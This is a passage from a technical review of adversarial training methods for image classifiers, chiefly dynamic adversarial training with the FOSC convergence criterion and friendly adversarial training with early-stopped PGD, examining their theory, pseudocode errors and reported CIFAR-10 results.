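Each pixel thus contributes the size of its gradient multiplied by the distance it could still move in the direction that raises the loss.

FOSC is zero if the gradient is zero or if every pixel has reached the edge of the budget on the side that raises the loss. Measuring only the size of the gradient would miss the second case, in which the loss would keep rising if the budget let the attack go further.

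As an example, take an image with three pixels, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a perturbation of (ε, −ε/2, 0). Then

$$c = 3.5\varepsilon-(2\varepsilon+0.5\varepsilon+0)=\varepsilon$$

The first pixel has no room left to move and contributes nothing. The second can move another ε/2 and the third can move a full ε, and each contributes 0.5ε. The total is ε, or about 0.031 with a budget of 8/255.

### The training procedure

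DAT sets a threshold for FOSC that falls linearly during training. In epoch t it is

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-t\,\frac{c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained for 120 epochs, with c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100. They suggest estimating c_max from the average FOSC of a batch of weak adversarial examples, such as those from FGSM. For each training batch, the procedure is as follows:

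1. Mark every image as active.
2. Take one PGD step on each active image and clip the result to the budget.
3. Compute FOSC for each image, and stop changing an image once its FOSC is at or below c_t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no image is active or the attack has taken its maximum number of steps, which was ten.
5. Update the model on the resulting images.

The inequality in step 3 of the printed pseudocode is reversed. It keeps an image active when its FOSC is at or below the threshold, so the attack would continue on images that have met the target and stop on those that haven't. The comment beside that line, the main text and the slides from the paper's ICML presentation all describe the opposite rule.

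Under this schedule, PGD stops at the three-pixel image above through epoch 93, when the threshold is 0.035. In epoch 94 the threshold falls to 0.030, so PGD continues. From epoch 100 the threshold is zero, so PGD runs all ten steps unless it reaches an exact stationary point.

The check adds little computation, because PGD needs the same gradient for its next step. But the attack on a batch runs until its slowest image is finished, so stopping early on some images does not necessarily save time.

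### Evidence for weak attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues tracked FOSC during standard adversarial training with ten-step PGD, using step sizes of ε/4 and ε/8. With both step sizes, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They concluded that PGD easily finds near-maximal adversarial examples early in training, and suspected that the model was overfitting to them.

To test this, they replaced PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 of the 120 epochs, then used PGD with steps of ε/4 as before. They report that the final model was significantly more robust than the one trained with PGD throughout. The later PGD attacks also converged better, and the measured FOSC density between 0 and 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

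This experiment is more direct evidence for a curriculum than the FOSC measurements, because it compares the robustness of the final models. Using FGSM for the first twenty epochs and then PGD also evidently avoids the complete failure that Mądry and colleagues saw when they used FGSM throughout. However, the experiment compares only two schedules and does not test the FOSC threshold, since switching from FGSM to PGD at a fixed epoch requires no measure of convergence.

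### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem for DAT. It concerns L_S(θ), the average worst-case loss over the training set, and rests on three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The gradients of the loss change at a limited rate. The constant L_θθ limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters, L_θx how fast it changes with the image, and L_xθ how fast the pixel gradient changes with the parameters.
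- **Local strong concavity.** Within the budget around each training image, the loss as a function of the image curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least μ.
- **Limited noise.** The gradient from a random batch has a variance of at most σ² around the gradient for the whole training set.

Suppose every attack reaches a FOSC of at most δ. With a suitable constant learning rate and a large enough number of updates T, the theorem gives

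$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2\big]\le 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\delta}{\mu}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the initial value of L_S and its minimum, and L = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ. The left side is the average squared size of the gradient during training, which is small when the model is near a stationary point of the worst-case loss. The first term on the right shrinks as training gets longer, but the second, which is the error from inexact attacks, does not.

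The proof uses strong concavity to show that if FOSC is at most δ, the altered image lies within √(δ/μ) of the true maximizer. By the smoothness assumption, the parameter gradient at the altered image then differs from the correct one by at most L_θx√(δ/μ). The rest of the proof is a standard analysis of gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients.

A larger δ only worsens the theorem's bound, so the bound is best when attacks converge fully from the first epoch. The theorem therefore limits the harm a weak attack can do to the optimization, but it does not show that weak early attacks are better than strong ones. It also concerns the training loss, whereas the case for a curriculum is about accuracy on test images.

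Strong concavity is the hardest assumption to defend. A strongly concave loss has only one maximum within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues' PGD restarts ended at many far-apart images. The assumption cannot hold exactly for a ReLU network. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its logits change linearly with the pixels around almost every image. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss there is linear or curves upwards.

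Wang and colleagues justify the assumption through distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against shifts in the whole data distribution. There, a large enough penalty on the size of the change can make the attacker's objective strongly concave. Adversarial training with a fixed budget has no such penalty. In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) adopt the same assumption and justification for a faster form of adversarial training that reuses some gradients. Their bound has the same first term, plus an error from inexact attacks. They acknowledge that their smoothness assumptions exclude ReLU networks.

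The attack's convergence has been proved without assuming concavity, but so far only in a much simpler setting. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-layer network with random weights, a smooth activation function, a squared-error loss and a Euclidean budget. It proves that if the network is wide and the budget is small, PGD comes close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. This supports using PGD at the very start of training, but it does not show that the local maximum is the highest one, or that the result still holds after the weights have changed.

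### Whether a low FOSC can come from a flat loss

FOSC scales with the gradient, so it can be low simply because the loss is nearly flat at the current image. The gradient can be zero at a maximum, but also at a minimum, at a saddle point or on a plateau.

How misleading FOSC is depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss is concave, it never rises above its linear extrapolation, so FOSC is an upper limit on the loss still to be gained, and a low value means that the attack is nearly finished. If the loss is convex, FOSC is only a lower limit, because the loss never falls below the extrapolation, and the attack may gain far more.

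The linear classifier in the first section has a convex loss. The table gives its loss and FOSC at each PGD step, and the same figures for a more confident version whose score on the clean image is 5 instead of 3. The budget is again 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Step | Loss, score 3 | FOSC, score 3 | Loss, score 5 | FOSC, score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
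| 2 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

For the confident classifier, FOSC is 0.08 after one step, although the attack can still raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.60. DAT's threshold starts at 0.5 and stays above 0.08 until about epoch 84, so until then the attack would stop after one step. Once the threshold is lower, the attack runs through all four steps, because FOSC rises before it falls to zero. For the less confident classifier, FOSC after one step is just above 0.5, so the attack runs to the end in every epoch. The schedule would therefore weaken the attack on the image the model classifies confidently and leave it at full strength on the other.

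Real networks may behave differently, and Wang and colleagues present evidence that FOSC tracks attack strength. They attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD-10 at 8/255 and sorted the altered test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy. If low FOSC had come mainly from flat regions around confidently classified images, those groups should have had lower loss and higher accuracy. In a separate sample of 20 images, FOSC fell consistently towards zero as PGD took more steps, while the loss levelled off at values that varied widely from image to image. That makes FOSC easier to compare across images than the loss.

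Early in training, FOSC may be low simply because the network's gradients are smaller, and these tests do not rule that out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient at the training adversarial examples. Under a fixed PGD attack, the norm grew as the model became more robust. They took this growth as a sign that the adversarial examples were getting worse, but they also took a small norm as a sign of a flat loss. Gradient growth alone could account for some of the rise in FOSC between epochs 10 and 60. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ would remove the effect of the gradient's size and leave a measure of how far the pixels could still usefully move, but Wang and colleagues' comparisons use the undivided value.

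FOSC has also helped detect gradient masking, though with the same limitation. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that some TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 produced models that only appeared robust. With a budget of 8/255, one such model was 28.7% accurate under PGD-10 but 10.4% accurate under AutoAttack. In one such run, FOSC rose sharply while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed, because the loss had become too rugged for PGD to converge. When Li and colleagues responded to high FOSC by adding noise to the next ten training batches, average AutoAttack accuracy recovered from 12.9% to 20.0%.

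Gradient masking can come from a rugged loss, which raises FOSC, or from the vanishing gradients of an extremely confident model, which lower it. A high FOSC is therefore a useful warning of masking, but a low one does not rule it out.

### Results on a small network

Wang and colleagues compared DAT with standard adversarial training and their own run of CAT, using an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The CW attack took 30 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

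| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.39 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | 66.31 | 48.65 | 44.39 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| CAT | 72.40 | 50.47 | 45.54 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| DAT | 72.17 | 52.81 | 48.06 | 42.40 | 37.26 |

On this network, DAT improved on standard training by 5.9 points on clean images, 2.4 under PGD-20 and 0.9 under CW. CAT gained about as much on clean images, but showed almost no change under PGD-20 and lost 0.6 points under CW.

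The network's small size may explain much of the benefit. After standard training, its clean accuracy was about 13 points below that of the narrower of Mądry and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks. Small networks cope worst with a strong attack, so they may also gain the most from starting with a weaker one. On MNIST, an easier task, DAT's advantage over standard training was less than one point on clean images and under PGD-20 and CW, with a budget of 0.3.

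The advantage over standard training tended to shrink as Wang and colleagues lowered the budget for both training and testing to 2/255. They attribute this to the inner maximization being easier in a smaller region, where the loss is closer to concave. Among models trained at 8/255, DAT beat CAT against PGD-10 attacks with the full budget, but the two performed similarly against attacks at 4/255 and 2/255.

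The larger gain that appears in black-box tests mostly reflects the methods' differences in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues created adversarial images with a separately trained ResNet-50 and tested the eight-layer models on them. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 65.60% for standard training, 71.13% for CAT and 72.02% for DAT, which they cite as evidence that weak attacks early in training improve robustness. But each figure is within 1.3 points of the same model's clean accuracy, so the attack had little effect on any of the models. DAT even scored higher on the transferred CW images (72.85%) than on clean ones (72.17%).

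### Results on a large network

The results on WideResNet, a much larger network, are less favourable for clean accuracy. The first column of figures repeats the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues published for their model. The budget is 8/255, and all figures are percentages.

| Test images | Mądry and colleagues | CAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.30 | 77.43 | 85.03 |
| FGSM | 56.10 | 57.17 | 63.53 |
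| PGD-20 | 45.80 | 46.06 | 48.70 |
| CW | 46.80 | 42.28 | 47.27 |

Compared with Mądry and colleagues' model, DAT was 2.9 points more accurate under PGD-20 and 2.3 points less accurate on clean images. This could be an ordinary trade of clean accuracy for robustness, like the one TRADES makes when its weight changes. DAT's advantage also varies with the attack, from 7.4 points under FGSM to 0.5 under CW, a margin-based attack that Wang and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. On this evidence, DAT was at most slightly more robust than Mądry and colleagues' model against a margin-based attack.

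CAT did worse, with clean accuracy almost ten points below that of Mądry and colleagues' model, nearly the same PGD-20 accuracy, and CW accuracy 4.5 points lower. Its robust accuracy was also far below what Cai and colleagues had claimed on other networks. Wang and colleagues describe CAT only as a gradual increase in PGD steps and do not mention quantization. If they left it out, the lower robust accuracy would be expected from Cai and colleagues' own tests without quantization. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain, because the same curriculum had raised it by six points on the small network.

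Wang and colleagues link DAT's robustness to better convergence at the end of training. On the small network, the density of low FOSC values late in training was over 40% for DAT, over 30% for CAT and under 30% for standard training, which broadly matches their order in robustness. But DAT controls FOSC directly, and a robust model may also have smaller gradients, so this does not show that better convergence caused the robustness.

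### Later versions of the idea

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the gradient norm in place of FOSC to decide when to add PGD steps. Their rule adds a step for the whole training set when the total norm exceeds a threshold. They compared it with seven-step PGD training on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using a validation set to choose the most robust checkpoint of each run. Clean accuracy rose from 80.07% to 80.82%, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 rose from 49.03% to 49.12%. Training took about 9% less time. Although the two methods also used different step sizes, the effect on accuracy was much smaller than DAT's on the eight-layer network.

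*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) later applied FOSC and its linear schedule to fine-tuning CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model fixed. On Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, training with the schedule gave 94.20% clean accuracy and 72.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 82.60% and 61.01% for ordinary PGD training. On two of the four datasets, ordinary PGD training collapsed to below 5% clean accuracy, while the model trained with the schedule remained usable. Umrajkar presents the method as a proof of concept and tested it only against PGD. The collapses suggest that a gradual start can stabilize fine-tuning, but comparison with a baseline that failed to train is a poor way to judge how much robustness the schedule adds.

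## Stopping the attack once the example is misclassified

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops PGD on each training image once the model misclassifies it, or a few steps later. Only images that withstand the attack get all the steps, so the average attack lengthens as the model improves. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, introduced the method and reported higher clean accuracy at similar robust accuracy. The paper supports FAT with a bound on robust error, which shows that low loss on FAT's training examples would imply robustness, but not that FAT produces a better model than standard adversarial training.

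### Cross-over mixture

Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider the min-max objective too pessimistic. PGD keeps altering an image after it has crossed the decision boundary, so the image can end up among those of another class. In their diagram of two classes of points, the altered points lie well inside the other class's region from about the sixth step of a ten-step attack. The model must then fit overlapping points with different labels. Zhang and colleagues call this overlap cross-over mixture, and argue that it makes training very difficult and sometimes makes it fail ("kills" it, in the wording of their title). An attack that stops just past the boundary causes much less overlap.

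"Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger" accepts that altered photographs from different classes may not overlap as pixels, and looks for the overlap inside the network instead. After a warm-up on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, an eight-layer network was given images altered by PGD-20 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). In a two-dimensional projection of the seventh layer's outputs, the two classes formed separate groups when the images were clean but mixed heavily when they were altered. The classes mixed only slightly when PGD stopped at the first misclassification. Plots for a larger network trained on all ten classes looked similar.

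These plots are weaker evidence than they appear. A network trained mainly on clean images has little defence, so twenty PGD steps can push almost any image far into the wrong class. The late layers determine the classification, so an image that the network confidently misclassifies must resemble the wrong class in those layers. The plots therefore mostly confirm that full-length PGD produces confident errors, while early-stopped PGD produces marginal ones.

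The mixture also doesn't have to last. If images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, as Li and Li assume, their altered versions never overlap in pixel space. They overlap only in the network's layers, which training is supposed to change. Heavy overlap at the start might still prevent a network from learning. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks predicted the same class for every image after PGD training. A strong attack can therefore prevent learning, but we don't know whether mixture was the cause in this case.

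Zhang, Xu and colleagues give two more reasons for a milder attack. First, they think defenders should use the attacker's criterion, which is only a confident mistake, whereas standard adversarial training maximizes the loss. Second, they appeal to curriculum learning, treating barely misclassified examples as the easy ones.

### The min-min objective

FAT keeps the outer minimization of standard adversarial training and changes the choice of altered image:

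$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_k L(\theta,x',k)\ge\rho$$

The constraint compares the loss for the correct label y with the loss for the model's most probable label. If the gap is positive, the model misclassifies the example. With cross-entropy, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, so the wrong label must be at least e^ρ times as probable as the correct one, which is 1.65 times for ρ = 0.5.

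Among all images within the budget that meet this condition, the objective selects the one with the lowest loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this image friendly adversarial data, and they call the whole problem min-min because the inner and outer problems are now both minimizations.

In the three-pixel example from the first section, the clean score is 3 and the attack can lower it to −1.8, where the loss is 1.95. With two classes, the gap in the constraint is the negative of the score. For ρ = 0.5, the friendly image therefore has a score of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97.

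If the attack could push the score to −10, the friendly loss would still be 0.97. With two classes, the friendly loss doesn't depend on how far past the margin the attack can push an image, provided the model classifies the clean image correctly. If no image within the budget meets the constraint, the problem as written has no solution, and FAT uses the highest-loss image it can find. For images that are correct when clean, the min-min objective is therefore the worst-case loss capped at log(1 + e^ρ).

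### PGD-K-τ line by line

FAT approximates the friendly image with an early-stopped attack called PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps after misclassification. The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. If no steps remain (K = 0), return the current image.
3. Classify the current image. If the model gets it wrong and τ = 0, return it.
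4. If the model gets it wrong and τ is positive, reduce τ by one.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step towards higher loss and clip the result to the budget.
6. Reduce K by one and go back to line 2.

The published pseudocode takes the class with the smallest output as the prediction. This must be a misprint, because the outputs are probabilities. The official code, in the repository *Friendly Adversarial Training*, uses the largest.

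Suppose that K = 10 and that an image is first misclassified after step 3. The prediction is checked before each step, so the check before step 4 is the first to show an error. With τ = 0, the attack ends after three steps. With τ = 1, τ is reduced to zero and PGD takes a fourth step. If the image is still misclassified at the next check, the attack ends.

An image that the model misclassifies when clean fails the first check, so it receives no attack steps with τ = 0 and one step with τ = 1. An image that the model never misclassifies receives all ten steps. The table lists the number of steps in each case, assuming that an image stays misclassified once it has crossed the boundary.

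| Image | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified when clean | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| First misclassified after step 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Never misclassified | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An image first misclassified after m steps receives min(m + τ, K) steps in total. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the same formula in different symbols. Setting τ = K turns early stopping off, so standard adversarial training is a special case of FAT.

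In the three-pixel example, FAT would use the step-3 image with τ = 0 and the step-4 image with τ = 1. The step-4 image is already the worst case, so allowing one extra step would make FAT train on the same image as standard adversarial training.

### How closely the algorithm follows the objective

Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe τ multiplied by the step size α as an approximation to ρ. But α is a change in pixel value and ρ is a difference in loss, so how much margin one step adds depends on the gradient. In the three-pixel example, each step of 2 lowers the score by 1.2, but would lower it by 2.4 if the classifier's weights were twice as large. The same τ therefore corresponds to different margins for different images, and for the same image at different points in training.

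PGD-K-τ also only tries to raise the loss. Suppose the model already misclassifies a clean image, with a score of −1.8. With ρ = 0.5, the min-min objective would lower the loss by changing the pixels until the score reached −0.5, whereas PGD-K-0 leaves the image unchanged. In their conference slides, also titled *Friendly Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) list finding a better way to realize the min-min objective as future work. The one alternative they tried doesn't clip the change to the budget, so only the size and number of steps limit it.

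Unlike the pseudocode, the official code for basic FAT adds uniform random noise, up to the full budget, before the first check. This affects the examples above, because an image misclassified at that check with τ = 0 enters training with noise added rather than in its clean form.

The code also removes finished images from the batch, so later steps process fewer images. The published step counts slightly overstate how much computation this saves. The code computes a gradient for every active image before it removes the finished ones, but its counter leaves out each finished image's last gradient, so an image that stops after three steps requires four gradient computations.

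### Which images get the strong attack

With a small τ, the attack runs longer on images that are harder to make the model misclassify. If the model misclassifies an image after one step, it trains on a version that is only marginally misclassified, even if more steps would have raised the loss much further. If it still classifies the image correctly after all ten steps, it trains on the result of the full attack. Standard adversarial training uses the full attack in both cases.

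When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. FAT therefore still pushes the model to correct its errors on fragile images, but it trains on more weakly attacked versions of them.

Other methods, such as MART, give the most weight in their penalty to the images that FAT attacks most briefly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* uses a similar weight based on the altered image. It also includes a version that combines this weight with FAT's early-stopped attack, so a fragile image gets a short attack but a heavily weighted penalty.

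### A curriculum that depends on the model

As a model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it. Suppose training halved the weights in the three-pixel example but kept the clean score at 3. Each step would then lower the score by 0.6, and four steps would use up the budget, leaving the score at 0.6. The attack would never succeed, so PGD would run for all K steps instead of stopping after three.

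Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained three networks and found that the average number of attack steps per image rose gradually, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they reduced the learning rate.

CAT lengthens the attack for every image at once, and DAT's convergence target depends only on the epoch. FAT stops the attack on each image based on the model's prediction for that image, so one image in a batch can receive zero steps while another receives ten.

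This difference matters most at the end of training. CAT's last lesson includes its longest attack, and DAT's target falls to zero whether or not the model has become robust. With a fixed, small τ, FAT never applies the full attack to an image that remains fragile, so a model that fails to become more robust continues to train on short attacks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues present FAT as automatic, in contrast to CAT and DAT. Yet for their main results on large networks, they also raised τ by hand:

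| Method | Epochs | Schedule for τ |
|---|---|---|
| FAT | 120 | 0, rising to 1 and 2 at epochs 50 and 90 |
| FAT for TRADES | 85 | 0, rising to 1, 2 and 3 at epochs 30, 50 and 70 |
| FAT for MART | 90 | 0, rising to 1, 2, 3 and 4 at epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80 |

These results therefore reflect early stopping combined with a timetable, and the timetable can make a large difference. At a step size of 0.007, four extra steps can move a pixel by 0.028, close to the whole budget of 0.031. By its last ten epochs, FAT for MART at that budget may have been training against nearly the full attack, even on fragile images.

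### The bound on robust error

The theoretical argument for FAT is an upper bound on robust error in the strict sense, written R_rob, which counts every input whose budget contains a misclassified image. For any classifier f and any non-negative loss L that is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, Theorem 1 of *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* gives

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le\mathbb E\big[L(f(X),Y)\big]+\mathbb E\big[L^*(f(X'),Y)\big]$$

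$$L^*=\begin{cases}\min L(f(X'),Y)+\rho & \text{if } f(X')\ne Y\\ \max L(f(X'),Y) & \text{if } f(X')=Y\end{cases}$$

Here X is the clean input, Y its label and X′ an altered version within the budget. If any images within the budget are misclassified, L* is the lowest loss among them, plus ρ. Otherwise, L* is the highest loss within the budget. Cross-entropy satisfies the condition on L if the logarithm has base 2, because a misclassified image then has a loss of at least 1.

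The proof can be much shorter than the published one. An input's robust error is 1 if the attacker can make the model misclassify it and 0 otherwise. L* is at least 1 in the first case and at least 0 in the second, so it is never smaller than the robust error. Averaging over inputs gives R_rob ≤ E[L*], without the clean-loss term.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use a longer derivation. They split the robust error, R_rob, into clean error and boundary error, as TRADES does, and bound the clean error by the clean loss. They then replace the boundary error with the probability that a misclassified image exists, which is R_rob. The inequality then becomes "R_rob is at most the clean loss plus R_rob", so the clean loss only makes the bound looser. The bound counts an input at least twice if the model misclassifies it even when clean. They nevertheless describe the bound as tight.

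Basic FAT also lacks the clean-loss term, because it updates the model only on the output of PGD-K-τ. The term is redundant, so the bound holds without it. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues label this term as responsible for clean accuracy, and it cannot explain the clean accuracy of an algorithm that does not use it. More generally, an upper bound on robust error cannot show that FAT makes fewer clean errors than standard training.

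### Why a tighter bound may not help

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that their bound is better than the one behind standard training because it is tighter. The lowest loss among misclassified images cannot exceed the highest, so this is true apart from the added ρ. (If the highest loss is 1.05, the lowest is 1.02 and ρ is 0.1, the friendly bound is the larger of the two.)

Minimizing a tighter upper bound on robust error does not necessarily produce a more robust model. Suppose model A has a robust error of 0.3 and model B has 0.4. A loose bound gives 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, while a tighter one gives 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The tighter bound is closer to the true error for both models, but minimizing it selects B, the less robust one.

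With two classes, the cap on the friendly loss removes the gradient on the images that need correcting. If the model classifies a clean image correctly but the attacker can get it misclassified by margin ρ, the lowest loss at that margin is always log(1 + e^ρ). A small change to the model leaves this value unchanged, so the ideal min-min loss has zero gradient on that image.

FAT still learns from these images because it finds the friendly image, holds it fixed and lowers the loss on it. In standard training, Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when its conditions hold. The theorem doesn't apply to the min-min objective because it requires the set of permitted images to stay the same as the parameters change, and the set of misclassified images changes with them. FAT's update is a reasonable way to correct a mistake, but it is not a descent step on the bound in Theorem 1.

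The loss that PGD-K-0 actually produces can also jump when the model improves slightly. In the three-pixel example, each step lowers the score by 1.2. If the clean score is just below 3.6, the image becomes misclassified at step 3 with a loss of about 0.69. If the clean score is just above 3.6, the attack takes a fourth step and the loss is about 1.46, more than twice as high.

Research on certified training shows that such irregularities can matter more than the tightness of the bound. To produce models whose robustness a program can prove, certified training computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trains the model to reduce it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of computing this bound on an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. The loosest, interval bound propagation, produced a network that was provably robust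 on 86.8% of images. hBox, which is always at least as tight, reached 83.7%, and the tightest method reached 70.2%.

Jovanović and colleagues proved that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter method could achieve certified robustness at least as high as a looser one. They attribute the worse results of tighter methods in practice to their training losses, which either jump or respond very irregularly to changes in the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) likewise concludes that certified training needs a smooth loss as well as a tight bound. Tightness alone is therefore a poor reason to expect better training. These results do not show that FAT's jumps do any harm, however, because its bound is of a different kind.

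### When the search misses a mistake

Theorem 1 also depends on correctly determining whether the budget contains a misclassified image, but PGD may fail to find one that exists. FAT then treats the input as robust and trains on the last image PGD reached. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 there, the loss in base 2 is 0.74. But if the budget contains a misclassified image elsewhere, this input counts as 1 in the robust error, so the computed loss is no longer an upper bound.

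An attack that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy can still miss a misclassified image. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, worked out here for ten classes. At one altered image, the model assigns 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to one wrong class and 0.10 to each of the others, so it classifies the image correctly with a cross-entropy of 2.21. At another altered image, it assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong class, so it misclassifies the image with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first image and misses the error.

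This weakness affects standard training too, and early stopping may partly correct it. PGD-K-0 checks the prediction before every step, so it keeps the first misclassified image it finds, even if further steps would lead to a correctly classified one with higher loss. Early stopping doesn't help if the attack never reaches a misclassified image.

Robey and colleagues agree with Zhang, Xu and colleagues that an attack should not maximize cross-entropy, but they propose a different correction. For each wrong class in turn, their attack maximizes the margin, which is that class's logit minus the correct class's logit. They prove that if these maximizations are exact, the attack finds a misclassified image whenever one exists. They train on the image with the largest margin the attack can find, whereas FAT looks for one with a small margin.

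### FAT for TRADES and FAT for MART

Early stopping can also replace the full attack in TRADES and MART. FAT for TRADES keeps the TRADES attack, including its slight initial noise, but stops it with the PGD-K-τ rule. This rule uses the true label, although the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the attack maximizes does not. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the resulting image in the TRADES loss and write the loss's weight 1/λ as β.

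The paper is inconsistent about the first term of this loss. Its equation for FAT for TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean image, as TRADES does, but its pseudocode applies it to the altered image. The difference matters because TRADES uses the clean term to protect clean accuracy. The official code in *Friendly Adversarial Training* computes this term from the model's outputs on clean images, so the pseudocode appears to contain a misprint. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* also states the method with clean inputs.

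FAT for MART generates adversarial examples with PGD-K-τ on cross-entropy and uses them in the original MART loss. In the official code, this attack also starts with only slight noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in the repository that when K = 10, setting τ to 10 recovers the original versions of both methods.

If the model already misclassifies the clean image, an attack with τ = 0 usually stops before its first step. The altered image is then almost identical to the clean one, so the divergence between the model's outputs on the two is close to zero. In TRADES, this leaves little more than ordinary training on the clean image. In MART, it undermines the main idea, which is to give this divergence a large weight on misclassified images, because the weight multiplies a value close to zero. The penalty returns only as τ rises, which happens after epoch 20 in FAT for MART.

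## What the friendly training experiments reported

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported that FAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points over standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, with nearly the same accuracy under PGD-20. Some of their models also beat the baselines under PGD-20, but most of those kept little or none of the gain in clean accuracy. For large networks, the researchers took the baselines from other papers or from released models, so differences in training could explain part of the gain. Their tests of τ on smaller networks avoid this problem.

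### Varying τ

FAT stops PGD τ steps after the model first misclassifies an image, so a small τ gives mild training examples. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* tested every value from 0 to 10 on the eight-layer network and on a ResNet-18. Each network trained for 80 epochs against a ten-step attack with a step size of 0.007 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The runs with τ = 10 serve as standard adversarial training under the same conditions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran each setting five times and plotted the median accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-100 and CW.

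Clean accuracy fell significantly as τ grew. Robust accuracy rose over the lowest values and levelled off at about τ = 2, after which a longer attack lowered clean accuracy without making the model more robust. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* concluded that choosing τ from 0, 1, 2 and 3 is enough.

This is the paper's best evidence for early stopping, because only τ changes between runs. Some levelling off is inevitable, because an attack that starts at the clean image can reach the edge of the budget in five steps, so values of τ above 5 make little difference to the training images. But robust accuracy stopped rising well before τ reached 5.

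This result comes from two networks much smaller than those in the main tables, and early stopping may help the larger networks less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also chose their range for τ using accuracy on the test images. The official code, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, likewise uses no validation set and measures test accuracy after every epoch. The resulting bias is probably small because there were so few values to choose from.

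For the large networks, τ increased in stages instead of staying fixed. The schedule for FAT for MART ended at 4, outside the paper's recommended range.

### Backward passes and training time

The compute needed for adversarial training depends mainly on the number of backward passes, which compute the gradients. Wang and colleagues, whose 2021 method lengthens the attack when the gradient norm grows, count (K + 1)MT backward passes for PGD-K training, where M is the number of batches and T the number of epochs. With K = 10, each batch needs ten passes for the attack and one to update the model.

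Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted the attack's passes per image in each of 100 epochs for the eight-layer network, ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 (a WideResNet with 34 layers). Standard adversarial training and TRADES use ten passes in every epoch, while FAT and FAT for TRADES used significantly fewer on average, especially with a small τ. The difference shrank during training as the models became harder to fool.

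As with DAT, fewer passes per image may not save a proportional amount of time, because each batch runs until the image that needs the most passes is finished. In the official code, later passes process fewer images, but a batch can still take ten passes.

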